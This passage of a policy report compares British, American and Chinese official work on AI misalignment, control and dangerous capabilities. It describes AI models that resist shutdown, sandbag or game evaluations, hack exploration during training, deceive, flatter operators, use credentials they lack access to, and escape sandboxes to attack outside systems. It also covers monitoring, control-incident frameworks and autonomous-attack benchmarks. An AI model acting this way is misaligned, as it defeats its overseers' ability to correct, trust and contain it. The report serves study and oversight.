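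UK AISI also researches solutions. Its March 2025 post, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, warned that models' abilities were growing faster than the means of limiting their harm. AISI's safeguards team attacks models' protections to test whether they would withstand determined attackers. Some of these attacks are automated, while in others specialists try to persuade a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team also studies attacks by third parties, such as planted instructions and corrupted training data.

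Open-weight models are harder for the safeguards team to protect, because developers cannot monitor for misuse or suspend accounts once users run a model on their own computers. The institute is investigating whether developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or remove it afterwards without damaging the model's other abilities. It leaves open whether a feasible solution exists.

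Another team studies how developers can safely use models that they do not fully trust.

### The alignment team's method

AISI's alignment team works on models too capable for people to reliably oversee or restrain. According to the agenda, no known method reliably prevents such a model from getting around its safeguards, so the team studies how to build one that does not attempt harm. In a companion post, AISI explains how it breaks this problem into smaller ones that outside specialists can solve.

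The team starts with a proposed way of aligning a model and sketches a safety case for it, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch sets out everything a developer would have to show, including points for which nobody has evidence yet. The team then identifies these gaps and tries to restate each as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. It looks for researchers in that field, many of whom have never worked on AI safety, offers some of them grants, and adds their results to the safety case.

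Honesty is the first property the team wants to secure. A deceptive model could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. If a model were honest, people could ask it whether a proposed plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than good values in general, and people can sometimes check it. But an honest model can still be mistaken, so honesty alone would not make its advice safe.

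The team's main example is debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose a developer wants a model to say whether a program of a million lines contains a hidden security flaw. Developers usually train models by rewarding good answers, but here no person can check the whole answer. In a debate, one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a human judge has to settle only a small disputed point. The designers want honest and accurate answers to be the winning strategy. To show that the training had worked, the developer would have to defend four claims:

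1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The model will behave in much the same way after release.
4. It is safe enough for the model to be right most of the time.

The second claim has a well-known gap. A dishonest debater might argue that the program is safe using a long chain of small, plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge has no reason to reject the argument. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

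A dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time, while an honest one may need exponential time to refute it. For example, if the work of producing an argument grows with the square of its length, and the work of refuting it doubles with every step, a 50-step argument takes 2,500 operations to produce and more than a quadrillion to refute. A faster computer would hardly help the honest debater, because each extra step would double the work again.

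The worry about dishonest AI is now a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The question is whether some rules of debate allow an honest debater to win without vastly more effort than a dishonest one. A mathematician can work on this without studying the other three claims. The team's own candidate is prover-estimator debate, which was unfinished when the post appeared. A solution may require stable arguments, in which a small error in one step does not overturn the conclusion, and the team wants to know how far it can relax that condition. The matching task for experimenters is to build a set of debates between real models and see whether obfuscated arguments appear.

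For the first claim, the team turns to a different field, learning theory, which is the mathematics of when training reaches the best available result. It hopes this will help rule out what it calls exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that the training never rewards or corrects it. For the third claim, the team suggests continuing to train the model after release, as conditions change.

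Even if theorists closed these gaps, the fourth claim would still be a problem. The team is seeking asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a model will have a certain property if it is trained with enough data, time and computing power. Such a proof usually allows a small error rate, ε. If ε is one in a million and the model makes ten million decisions, it will get about ten wrong. Ten random mistakes might be tolerable, but an advanced model that could choose its mistakes could make them where they would do the most damage.

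Researchers can only test alignment methods on present models, but the tests have to provide evidence about future ones. The team describes an approach in which one group of researchers deliberately trains bad goals into a model. A second group applies an alignment method without knowing what the first group did, and everyone then checks how much of the bad behaviour remains. As with a medical trial on an artificially induced disease, the results may not carry over to naturally occurring cases, because goals that a model acquires by accident may be harder to remove.

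A reader who commented on the post did not expect debate to work, but thought that solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. This is an advantage of the method, because a theorem about exploration in training would also help other alignment proposals. The reader doubted that every gap was small enough to define. "Systematic human error", for instance, could grow to include almost every way in which people misjudge AI. The reply in the discussion was to assume only that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, and to design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer. This assumption makes the problem manageable, but the size of that share is hard to check.

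The team admits it is far from being able to complete such a safety case. Its research is still the clearest example in the three countries' official texts of a government body studying misalignment as a scientific problem in its own right.

### The October 2026 post and the British label

On 12 October 2026 the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. According to AISI's summary, the post covers the challenges facing leading developers, the technical practices they need most urgently, and how the institute will work with industry and others to develop those practices. The 2025 agenda already included best practices and standards as one way for the institute to have influence, so the research questions probably remain much the same. The post seems to shift the emphasis from model capabilities to how developers should respond to them.

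The timing suggests that recent incidents played a part. Earlier in the year, the institute had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. On the day of the post, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would help develop ways to respond to and contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also suggested that Britain could build expertise in AI verification, which means checking that AI systems comply with rules and safety standards. The institute had temporarily lost access to American models because the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States, so parts of the British agenda depend on decisions in Washington.

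The label "misalignment and dangerous capabilities" accurately describes much of the British agenda. The work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons concerns dangerous capabilities, and the alignment team's work and much of the autonomous systems work concern misalignment. But the label leaves out human influence and societal resilience, and it fits criminal misuse only loosely, because advice on embezzlement is harmful but not catastrophic. It also doesn't show how much of the British work concerns controllability, supposedly a Chinese speciality. TC260 wants to protect people's ability to direct and interrupt AI, and the autonomous systems team is studying the same ability when it asks whether a model could escape human restrictions.

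### CAISI's mandate and the AI Action Plan

In its mandate for CAISI, NIST tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it flawed software. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might hide its goals, so the focus on demonstrable risks favours work on dangerous capabilities over the problems that the British alignment team studies. The mandate's tasks do not include finding out why models acquire unintended goals or how to train models without them.

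The part of CAISI's mandate closest to misalignment is the task of looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. A misaligned model, like one with a backdoor, might behave well until circumstances change, so methods for finding backdoors could also help to find misalignment. However, the task covers only adversaries' systems, and an American model could develop covert behaviour without any adversary's help.

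The focus on dangerous capabilities predates the Trump administration's changes. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, drafted guidelines on managing misuse risk, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is broader. Its research items are interpretability, control, robustness and evaluation. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and robustness researchers try to keep a model reliable when conditions change or someone attacks it. Both kinds of research could reveal or reduce misalignment, but a defence ministry that only wanted dependable software would also fund them. The plan therefore gives American agencies a reason to support research that is useful for alignment, even if they don't call it alignment research.

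The plan also has an item on incident response, which has led to much of NIST's recent work on agents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, quotes the passage. The White House wants government and industry to cover AI failures in their existing emergency procedures, so that a failing system does as little harm as possible to critical services and infrastructure. This treats misbehaving AI much like a power cut or a hacked network, with more emphasis on limiting the damage than on preventing the fault.

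### American work on agents

CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could already work alone for hours, write programs, manage email and shop, but businesses might hesitate to use them without confidence in their reliability. The initiative supports standards written by industry, open technical protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

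The research part concerns how a computer system can know which agent it is dealing with and on whose behalf the agent acts. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists research on authentication and identity, along with security evaluations that would help customers compare products. If a travel agent's software asks an airline to cancel a passenger's flight, for example, the airline needs proof that the passenger authorised it. TC260 recommends that each agent have its own identity and limited permissions, so engineers in China and the United States are working on nearly the same problem. Neither approach shows whether a properly identified agent will do what its owner wants.

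Other American research concerns measurement. One NIST paper argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which is close to the aim of UK AISI's science of evaluation team. NIST (2026) also drew on three 2025 CAISI workshops and a literature review to compile open questions about monitoring AI after release. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, so that a model cannot score well simply because it saw the answers in training.

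American officials came closest to addressing misalignment in October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices, introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the limits the operator set for the task or for human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target.

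An operator might ask an agent to repair a program, and the agent might find a colleague's password and use it to open a file it lacks access to. Because nobody told it to use the password, this is a control incident if the action is significant enough. If a malicious web page had told the agent to use the password, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the case would be an ordinary attack. Another agent might stay within its permissions but tell its operator that a bad program is excellent, because flattery earned it good ratings in training. That agent is misaligned, but there is no control incident because it has not bypassed any control.

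The new term therefore covers the part of misalignment that a security team can observe. A company that has to act within minutes can apply it without first determining the model's underlying goals. But a model with a harmful tendency it has not yet acted on would usually go unnoticed. The agencies also have a category for near misses, though it applies to events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

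The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Their measures include limited permissions, monitored network connections and ways to stop an agent quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes further plans for guidance on unintended actions and for research on recording and tracing what AI systems do. Participants at NIST's workshop in May warned that an agent's failure might unfold faster than people could react. If they are right, researchers will need to determine which decisions an automatic system can safely make before a person can respond.

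### Alignment as a task for companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in September 2026, does mention alignment. Under the accord, companies should monitor their most advanced models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). They should also commission outside assessments and give the results to independent committees of their boards. The accord is voluntary and leaves companies to decide how to measure alignment. The dangers it names are mostly those in CAISI's mandate: cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems.

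The US government may soon set new priorities. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the reporting of breaches, according to TechRadar. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the force will probably focus more on security threats than on alignment theory, although the recent incidents make misbehaving agents hard to ignore.

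The term "dangerous capabilities" describes the American agenda accurately, but "misalignment" describes it only in part. American officials have started to deal with misaligned behaviour once it breaks an operator's rules, and the Action Plan's research items could help to explain it, but CAISI has no published programme like that of the British alignment team. Neither term covers the competition with China that runs through CAISI's mandate. The centre assesses rivals' systems, tracks how widely people use foreign models, and works for American dominance of technical standards. A foreign model's popularity is not a safety fault, and neither is the shortage of chips that TC260 includes among its inherent risks.

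## How far the official texts agree

The three governments have published so much about AI that a reader can find quotations to support almost any comparison between them. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by reading a fixed set of 44 Chinese and American documents line by line and sorting the relevant passages into the same categories. They found at least partial agreement on almost every risk, but little Chinese discussion of AI that might evade human control.

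### The document-coding study

The team took government documents from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and from a 2023 report on China by the research group Concordia AI. It added white papers and model release papers from large AI companies, since these companies influence policy and show how they apply it. Thirty of the documents were Chinese and 14 were American. Most dated from 2023 or later, but the team kept some older ones that still mattered, such as China's rules on recommendation algorithms. It left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This removed much of the diplomatic wording that complicates other comparisons.

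Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the original texts and labelled passages with an adapted version of AGORA, Georgetown University's scheme for classifying AI laws. A passage could have several labels, so a rule that companies must test whether a chatbot will write malware, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and evaluations. They labelled 241 Chinese and 189 American passages. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed in each category, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with clear differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

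| Overlap | Risks | Ways of dealing with them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; opaque reasoning; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

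The strong grades are less informative than they look, because any regulator wants products that work and customers who know what they are using. The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities is an average of very uneven results. Both sides worried about chemical and biological weapons and about AI that writes malware. Concern about AI's ability to persuade people was mostly American. Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human oversight, and much wider discussion of these risks in the United States.

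The team did not formally measure how consistently its members applied the labels, so another team might have graded a borderline category differently. It also read no British documents. The main limitation is the age of the American material. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the analysis relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded after the team finished its work.

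### What has changed since

Much of the agreement on technical faults remains after the end of the Biden order. TC260 still lists opaque reasoning and poor robustness among the inherent risks in version 3.0 of its Framework, and the White House included research on interpretability and robustness in its 2025 Action Plan. A difference in tone that Siddiqui and colleagues noticed has also lasted. American writers were more hopeful about explaining how models work, while Chinese writers mostly described opacity as inherent in the technology.

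Agreement on dangerous capabilities has probably grown. The American testing centre kept working on cyber, biological and chemical dangers when it lost the word "safety" from its name. In China, the evidence in early 2024 was weak, because TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft. But that September, the committee warned in the first version of the Framework that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it kept the subject in version 2.0. In November 2025, the Chinese government warned about the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals in a white paper on arms control. Concordia AI said in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it believed this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. The white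 paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI.

The finding on autonomy is out of date. TC260 released the first version of the Framework in September 2024, about three months after the team finished its analysis. According to Outlook India, which drew on Reuters reporting, TC260 already thought a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. By 2026 it was citing reported cases of models disabling their shutdown scripts.

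In 2024 the Americans were also more worried than the Chinese about a rival's progress in cyberattack capabilities. China now shares that concern. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, Outlook India reports.

Other points of agreement have weakened on the American side. Much of the American material on bias came from the Biden order, and bias is not among NIST's examples of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI, whereas TC260 still lists it. The order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Siddiqui and colleagues had compared this requirement with China's algorithm registration system, but the comparison no longer holds. The two sides have moved closer on outside audits. Chinese companies used to treat outside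 testing mainly as an option if they lacked the skills themselves, but officials now want outsiders to verify companies' own assessments, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes a similar request.

Siddiqui and colleagues also concluded that both countries wanted evaluations but tested for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, later confirmed this in a November 2025 report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

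### Three cases

General categories can make two research programmes look more or less alike than they are, so it helps to compare how the texts of all three countries treat a few specific failures.

| Failure | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides its abilities from testers | Behaviour that departs from expectations, a flaw in the model | Sandbagging, a research topic for UK AISI | No separate term; CAISI looks for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
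| A model helps with a biological weapon | Loss of control over weapons knowledge; related tests come under content security | Dual-use science | Biosecurity, a "demonstrable risk" |
| A model produces forbidden political content | Unlawful output, a content security failure | No place in UK AISI's research agenda | Not among CAISI's demonstrable risks; officials object to censorship |

Chinese and British researchers who study hidden abilities are working on the same problem, although they use different terms. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a second report, on AI safety governance in industry, discusses models that comply with the rules only on the surface. It cites a study in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely when they were being tested than in ordinary use. The report recommends what it calls autonomy testing and describes three methods, all from Western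 researchers. The first is to confuse the model about whether it is in training, in a test or in use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour. The second is to hide a test of a dangerous ability, such as one in chemistry or biology, inside a task that looks routine. The third is to monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. All three methods would be familiar to British researchers who study sandbagging. A model pretending to be bad at chemistry would not necessarily count as a "control incident" in the American sense.

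The official texts are harder to compare on help with biological weapons. All three countries name the danger, but they may test for different things. When Siddiqui and colleagues examined CAICT's safety benchmark, hazardous chemicals were one of more than 20 items and came under content security, alongside gambling and pornography, so testers were checking whether the model had produced forbidden text. The Biden order was concerned with how much more a model would help someone than the internet alone.

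Content tests and uplift studies can give opposite results. Suppose a model refuses a hundred direct questions about a toxin. It passes the content test, but it might still help a novice solve the laboratory problems involved in making the toxin, as long as no question mentions it. Another model might fail for repeating a textbook paragraph about the toxin that anyone could find in a library. An uplift study could reverse both results. Content tests are still useful, because they cost little to run and a model that openly gives out recipes should not pass. But a good Chinese result on such a test would not show whether the model provides uplift, which is the risk that the Biden order addressed and is closer to what matters for public safety.

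CAICT's attention to weapons risks also varies between documents. Its November 2025 report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Two months later, CAICT's report on governance in industry noted that companies find it hard to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons.

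Forbidden political content is the real difference between the agendas. A British or American institute has no reason to study how to stop a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party. The methods can still overlap. For "safety alignment", CAICT recommends direct preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers and adjust it to favour the better ones. Each pair might contrast a refusal with a recipe for nerve gas, or an approved opinion with a banned one. The calculation is the same in both cases, so an improvement in the method could serve either purpose.

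"Alignment" thus refers to partly different research, and "red line" also has more than one meaning. In an update to its benchmark, CAICT renamed the content security category "bottom lines/red lines". Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting in Beijing had earlier used "red lines" for actions such as an AI system copying itself or deceiving regulators. A Chinese announcement that a model respects all red lines could therefore mean that the model is safe in the scientists' sense, or only that it produced no illegal text.

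Translation can also hide common ground. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, then president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and six co-authors. The paper lists the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one source of danger. In parts of the paper, "consciousness" seems to mean a model's awareness of its own situation and its ability to scheme against its operators, both standard topics in Western safety research, but an English-speaking engineer might dismiss the phrase as philosophy. A better translation would not remove every difficulty, because the paper uses the same word elsewhere for efficient, humanlike learning, and Logogram finds the paper confused in places.

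### What "controllability" means

"Controllable" is the hardest word to interpret. It comes from the usual label for the Chinese agenda, "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控) AI, which TC260 makes a guiding principle of the Framework. Controllability may be the Chinese name for the loss-of-control problem, or it may mean that the state should control AI companies, their systems and the content those systems produce.

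Chinese writers use "controllable" in both ways, sometimes in the same document. CAICT's January 2026 report has a passage on safety and controllability that covers invented answers and models that resist shutdown, citing a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model did so in 7 of 100 tests. Later, the report describes how the technology company Ant Group makes generated content more "safe and controllable" with software that recognises off-limits material, users' intentions and the topic of a conversation. Elsewhere, banks keep outside technology "safe and controllable" by running models on their own computers, which protects their data. Only the passage on shutdown concerns loss of control as British researchers use the term.

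The official statements of the past few years support the first reading more strongly than the word itself does. Many of them are in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. Two examples concern human control of AI rather than censorship. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". Three years earlier China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had compared unregulated AI to a runaway horse and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

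MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they can't be used to measure how often Chinese officials talk about other matters. Several entries discuss global governance in general and do not mention loss of control. The memo also describes the CnAISDA network as a full institute and dates its founding four months too late. The quotations are still useful evidence of what senior officials were prepared to say in public.

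Some of that evidence is less independent than it looks. Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is always under human control. Two months later, TC260 listed the same four measures, in the same order and for the same purpose, in principle 1.5 of the Framework. The committee was almost certainly repeating the president, so the two texts are better evidence of a single decision at the top than of two bodies reaching the same conclusion. Even so, the president's words may be the strongest reason a Chinese official could have to take a subject seriously.

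More specific texts also support the first reading. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website links preventing loss of control to human survival and mentions a scenario of AI "breaking loose". Officials would not need to plan for recovery from an agent that has left its sandbox if controllability meant only obedience to the censors.

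The second reading also has support, mostly from what the Chinese system requires and tests. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the internet regulator and submit security assessments. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations paid more attention to politically sensitive content than to capabilities relevant to national security, though not exclusively. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state supervision to contain its risks. This confidence would be misplaced if a model could deceive inspectors, a risk TC260 itself warns about.

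Chinese diplomats combine the two meanings. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". In the same remarks, he promises laws and ethical rules that will make it "safe, reliable and controllable".

### How high loss of control ranks

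CAICT recognised loss of control as a risk in its November 2025 report but did not give it top priority. It proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave top priority to severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are less severe but common. It gave medium to low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in systems with general, humanlike abilities, because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

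This ranking is the clearest evidence that an influential Chinese body does not treat the most extreme form of loss of control as urgent. CAICT discussed loss of control as a separate danger, so the ranking doesn't show that controllability means censorship. CAISI, the American centre, follows similar reasoning, since its focus on demonstrable risks also favours harms that a tester can observe now. On this point CAICT and CAISI are closer to each other than either is to the British alignment team, which works on models that do not yet exist.

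CAICT's own tests fit the ranking. Alongside the report, it published an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models, which it tested for cyber misuse because that was a present danger it could measure. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk.

The ranking may already be out of date, because CAICT made it before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. By CAICT's own criteria, such an event should raise the estimated likelihood, at least for existing agents. Chinese officials seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Outlook India reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems.

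The ranking supports Brian Tse's view that Chinese and American experts frame and prioritise risks differently, a view the Framework alone could not support. However, Tse's group, Concordia AI, wrote the English account of CAICT's ranking and supplied some of the document list for the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety comes through this group, so its judgements about emphasis need checking against the Chinese originals where possible.

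### What the scientists think

Leading Chinese scientists often sound more worried than CAICT. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, according to MIRI. Both belong to CnAISDA's leadership. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He sees a conflict between making machines intelligent and keeping them under control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot obey completely. If he is right, the systems that China most wants to build cannot be perfectly controllable.

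Their public statements should be read with some care. Logogram, which is sympathetic but critical, notes that prominent Chinese experts rarely contradict the party's position and sometimes repeat messages from officials. They have more freedom when the leadership has not yet settled on a view. Some may also want to appear farsighted to colleagues abroad. But Logogram argues that the warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most of those it examined were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and were not publicized in English. Zhang also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

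The scientists' own institutions give better evidence of how serious they are. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and later argued that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. Yet his institution, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Logogram has doubts about the theory behind Zhou's programme, but his concern has at least led to experiments.

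Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or release of AI that might threaten human survival, according to AI Safety in China. This would combine the two meanings of control, because the state would control companies to keep machines under human control. Zhou wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse, and he admits that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

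## What Shanghai AI Laboratory tests

Zhou Bowen believes that AI safety should improve as fast as AI capability. He calls this the 45-degree law, because equal progress in both would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph. His institution, Shanghai AI Laboratory, turned this view into a testing programme in July 2025. At that month's World AI Conference, it released a framework for managing severe risks from AI and a technical report that applied the framework to 18 models. The laboratory chose to test seven risks, none of which concerns forbidden political content.

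### The framework and its thresholds

The laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the research group Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, with advice on every stage from identifying a risk to reducing it. The framework is part of a wider programme called SafeWork, whose other projects include formally verifying the programs that AI agents write and training a reasoning model to behave more safely.

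On its web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory sorts risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operator mistakes or model misjudgements, and systemic risks come from institutions that have not adapted to the technology.

Loss of control can be active, when a system works against its operators, or passive, when people gradually stop supervising it. For example, a bank has passively lost control if it lets a model approve more and more loans until no employee understands the decisions, even if the model has always followed its instructions. Testing a model can reveal active loss of control, but passive loss depends mostly on what the bank does.

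The analysis of each risk has three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model operates and the resources available there. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, and the enabling capability is what the model must be able to do. For example, a model that can find software flaws is much less dangerous on a computer with no network connection than when used by a gang that controls thousands of hijacked machines.

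The laboratory then sets two thresholds. A red line marks an outcome it considers intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning of a threat that could lead there. Below the yellow line is the green zone, where developers can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, release or both.

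### Cyberattack as an example

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) distinguishes between models that help a human carry out a cyberattack and models that attack alone. In the first case, the threat source is a person with some knowledge of hacking who wants to exploit known weaknesses. The test environment is a sandbox with hacking tools and internet access. The enabling capability combines knowledge of computer security with general skill in reasoning, programming and using tools.

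The testers measured this capability with CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions for professionals. In each task, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, for instance by breaking into a practice server or cracking a code. Each model attempted each task once, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. A model's safety score was 1 minus the share of tasks it solved.

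DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of 40 tasks, which gave it a safety score of 0.75. The laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6, so a model would have to solve 17 tasks to fall below it. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore in the green zone for this risk.

By a standard statistical calculation, a model that succeeds at 10 of 40 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%, and the yellow line is at 40%. A real attacker could also give the model more time and more attempts, which might raise its success rate. The laboratory wrote that it could not rule out that some models had crossed the line, although all their scores were on the safe side. It advised developers of models near the line to add protections.

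The laboratory built its own test of autonomous attacks, PACEbench, which has 15 scenarios. Nine involve a single known flaw, three involve several machines at once, and two require the model to get past a firewall. The last is a chained attack, in which the model must break into one part of a network and use what it finds there to reach another. Models had up to five attempts at each scenario and 150 steps per attempt.

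Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on PACEbench, with 41.7%, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini with 38.3%. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the open-weight models, reached only 13.3%. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-configured one or completed the chained attack. Many were distracted by machines that had no flaw, so their success against a single target poorly predicted how they would do on a realistic network.

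The yellow line for autonomous attacks is a safety score of 0.5, and a model stays in the green zone unless it scores below that. The single-flaw and multi-machine scenarios together carry half the marks. A model that succeeded in all 12 of them but failed at the firewalls and the chained attack would therefore score 0.5 and stay in the green zone, even though most companies would consider it a threat to their networks.

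Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved two of the 40 competition tasks with step-by-step reasoning switched off and seven with it switched on. Switching it on changed the model's scores on four written tests of security knowledge by less than four percentage points, so a regulator who relied on written tests would have missed most of the increase in risk.

### The seven risk areas in July 2025

Eight of the 18 models came from China, nine from the United States and one from France. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Thirteen were open-weight, and the five closed models were all American. For the competition tasks and the biology tests, the laboratory used Inspect, free software from UK AISI. Chinese and British testers therefore already share some tools, which makes it easier for them to repeat each other's experiments.

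| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hacking tasks and autonomous attacks on practice systems | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
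| Deception | Dishonesty under pressure; sandbagging | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Seeming to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

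The biology results are the most worrying in the table, although the verdict is tentative. One test, BioLP-Bench, has 800 cases made by inserting errors into laboratory procedures. Human experts find the critical error in 38.4% of cases. o4-mini found it in 45.1%, and several other models also beat the experts. On a multiple-choice test about similar procedures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, just below the experts' 79%. Models did worse on a set of hard questions about molecular cloning, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.5% and experts 60%.

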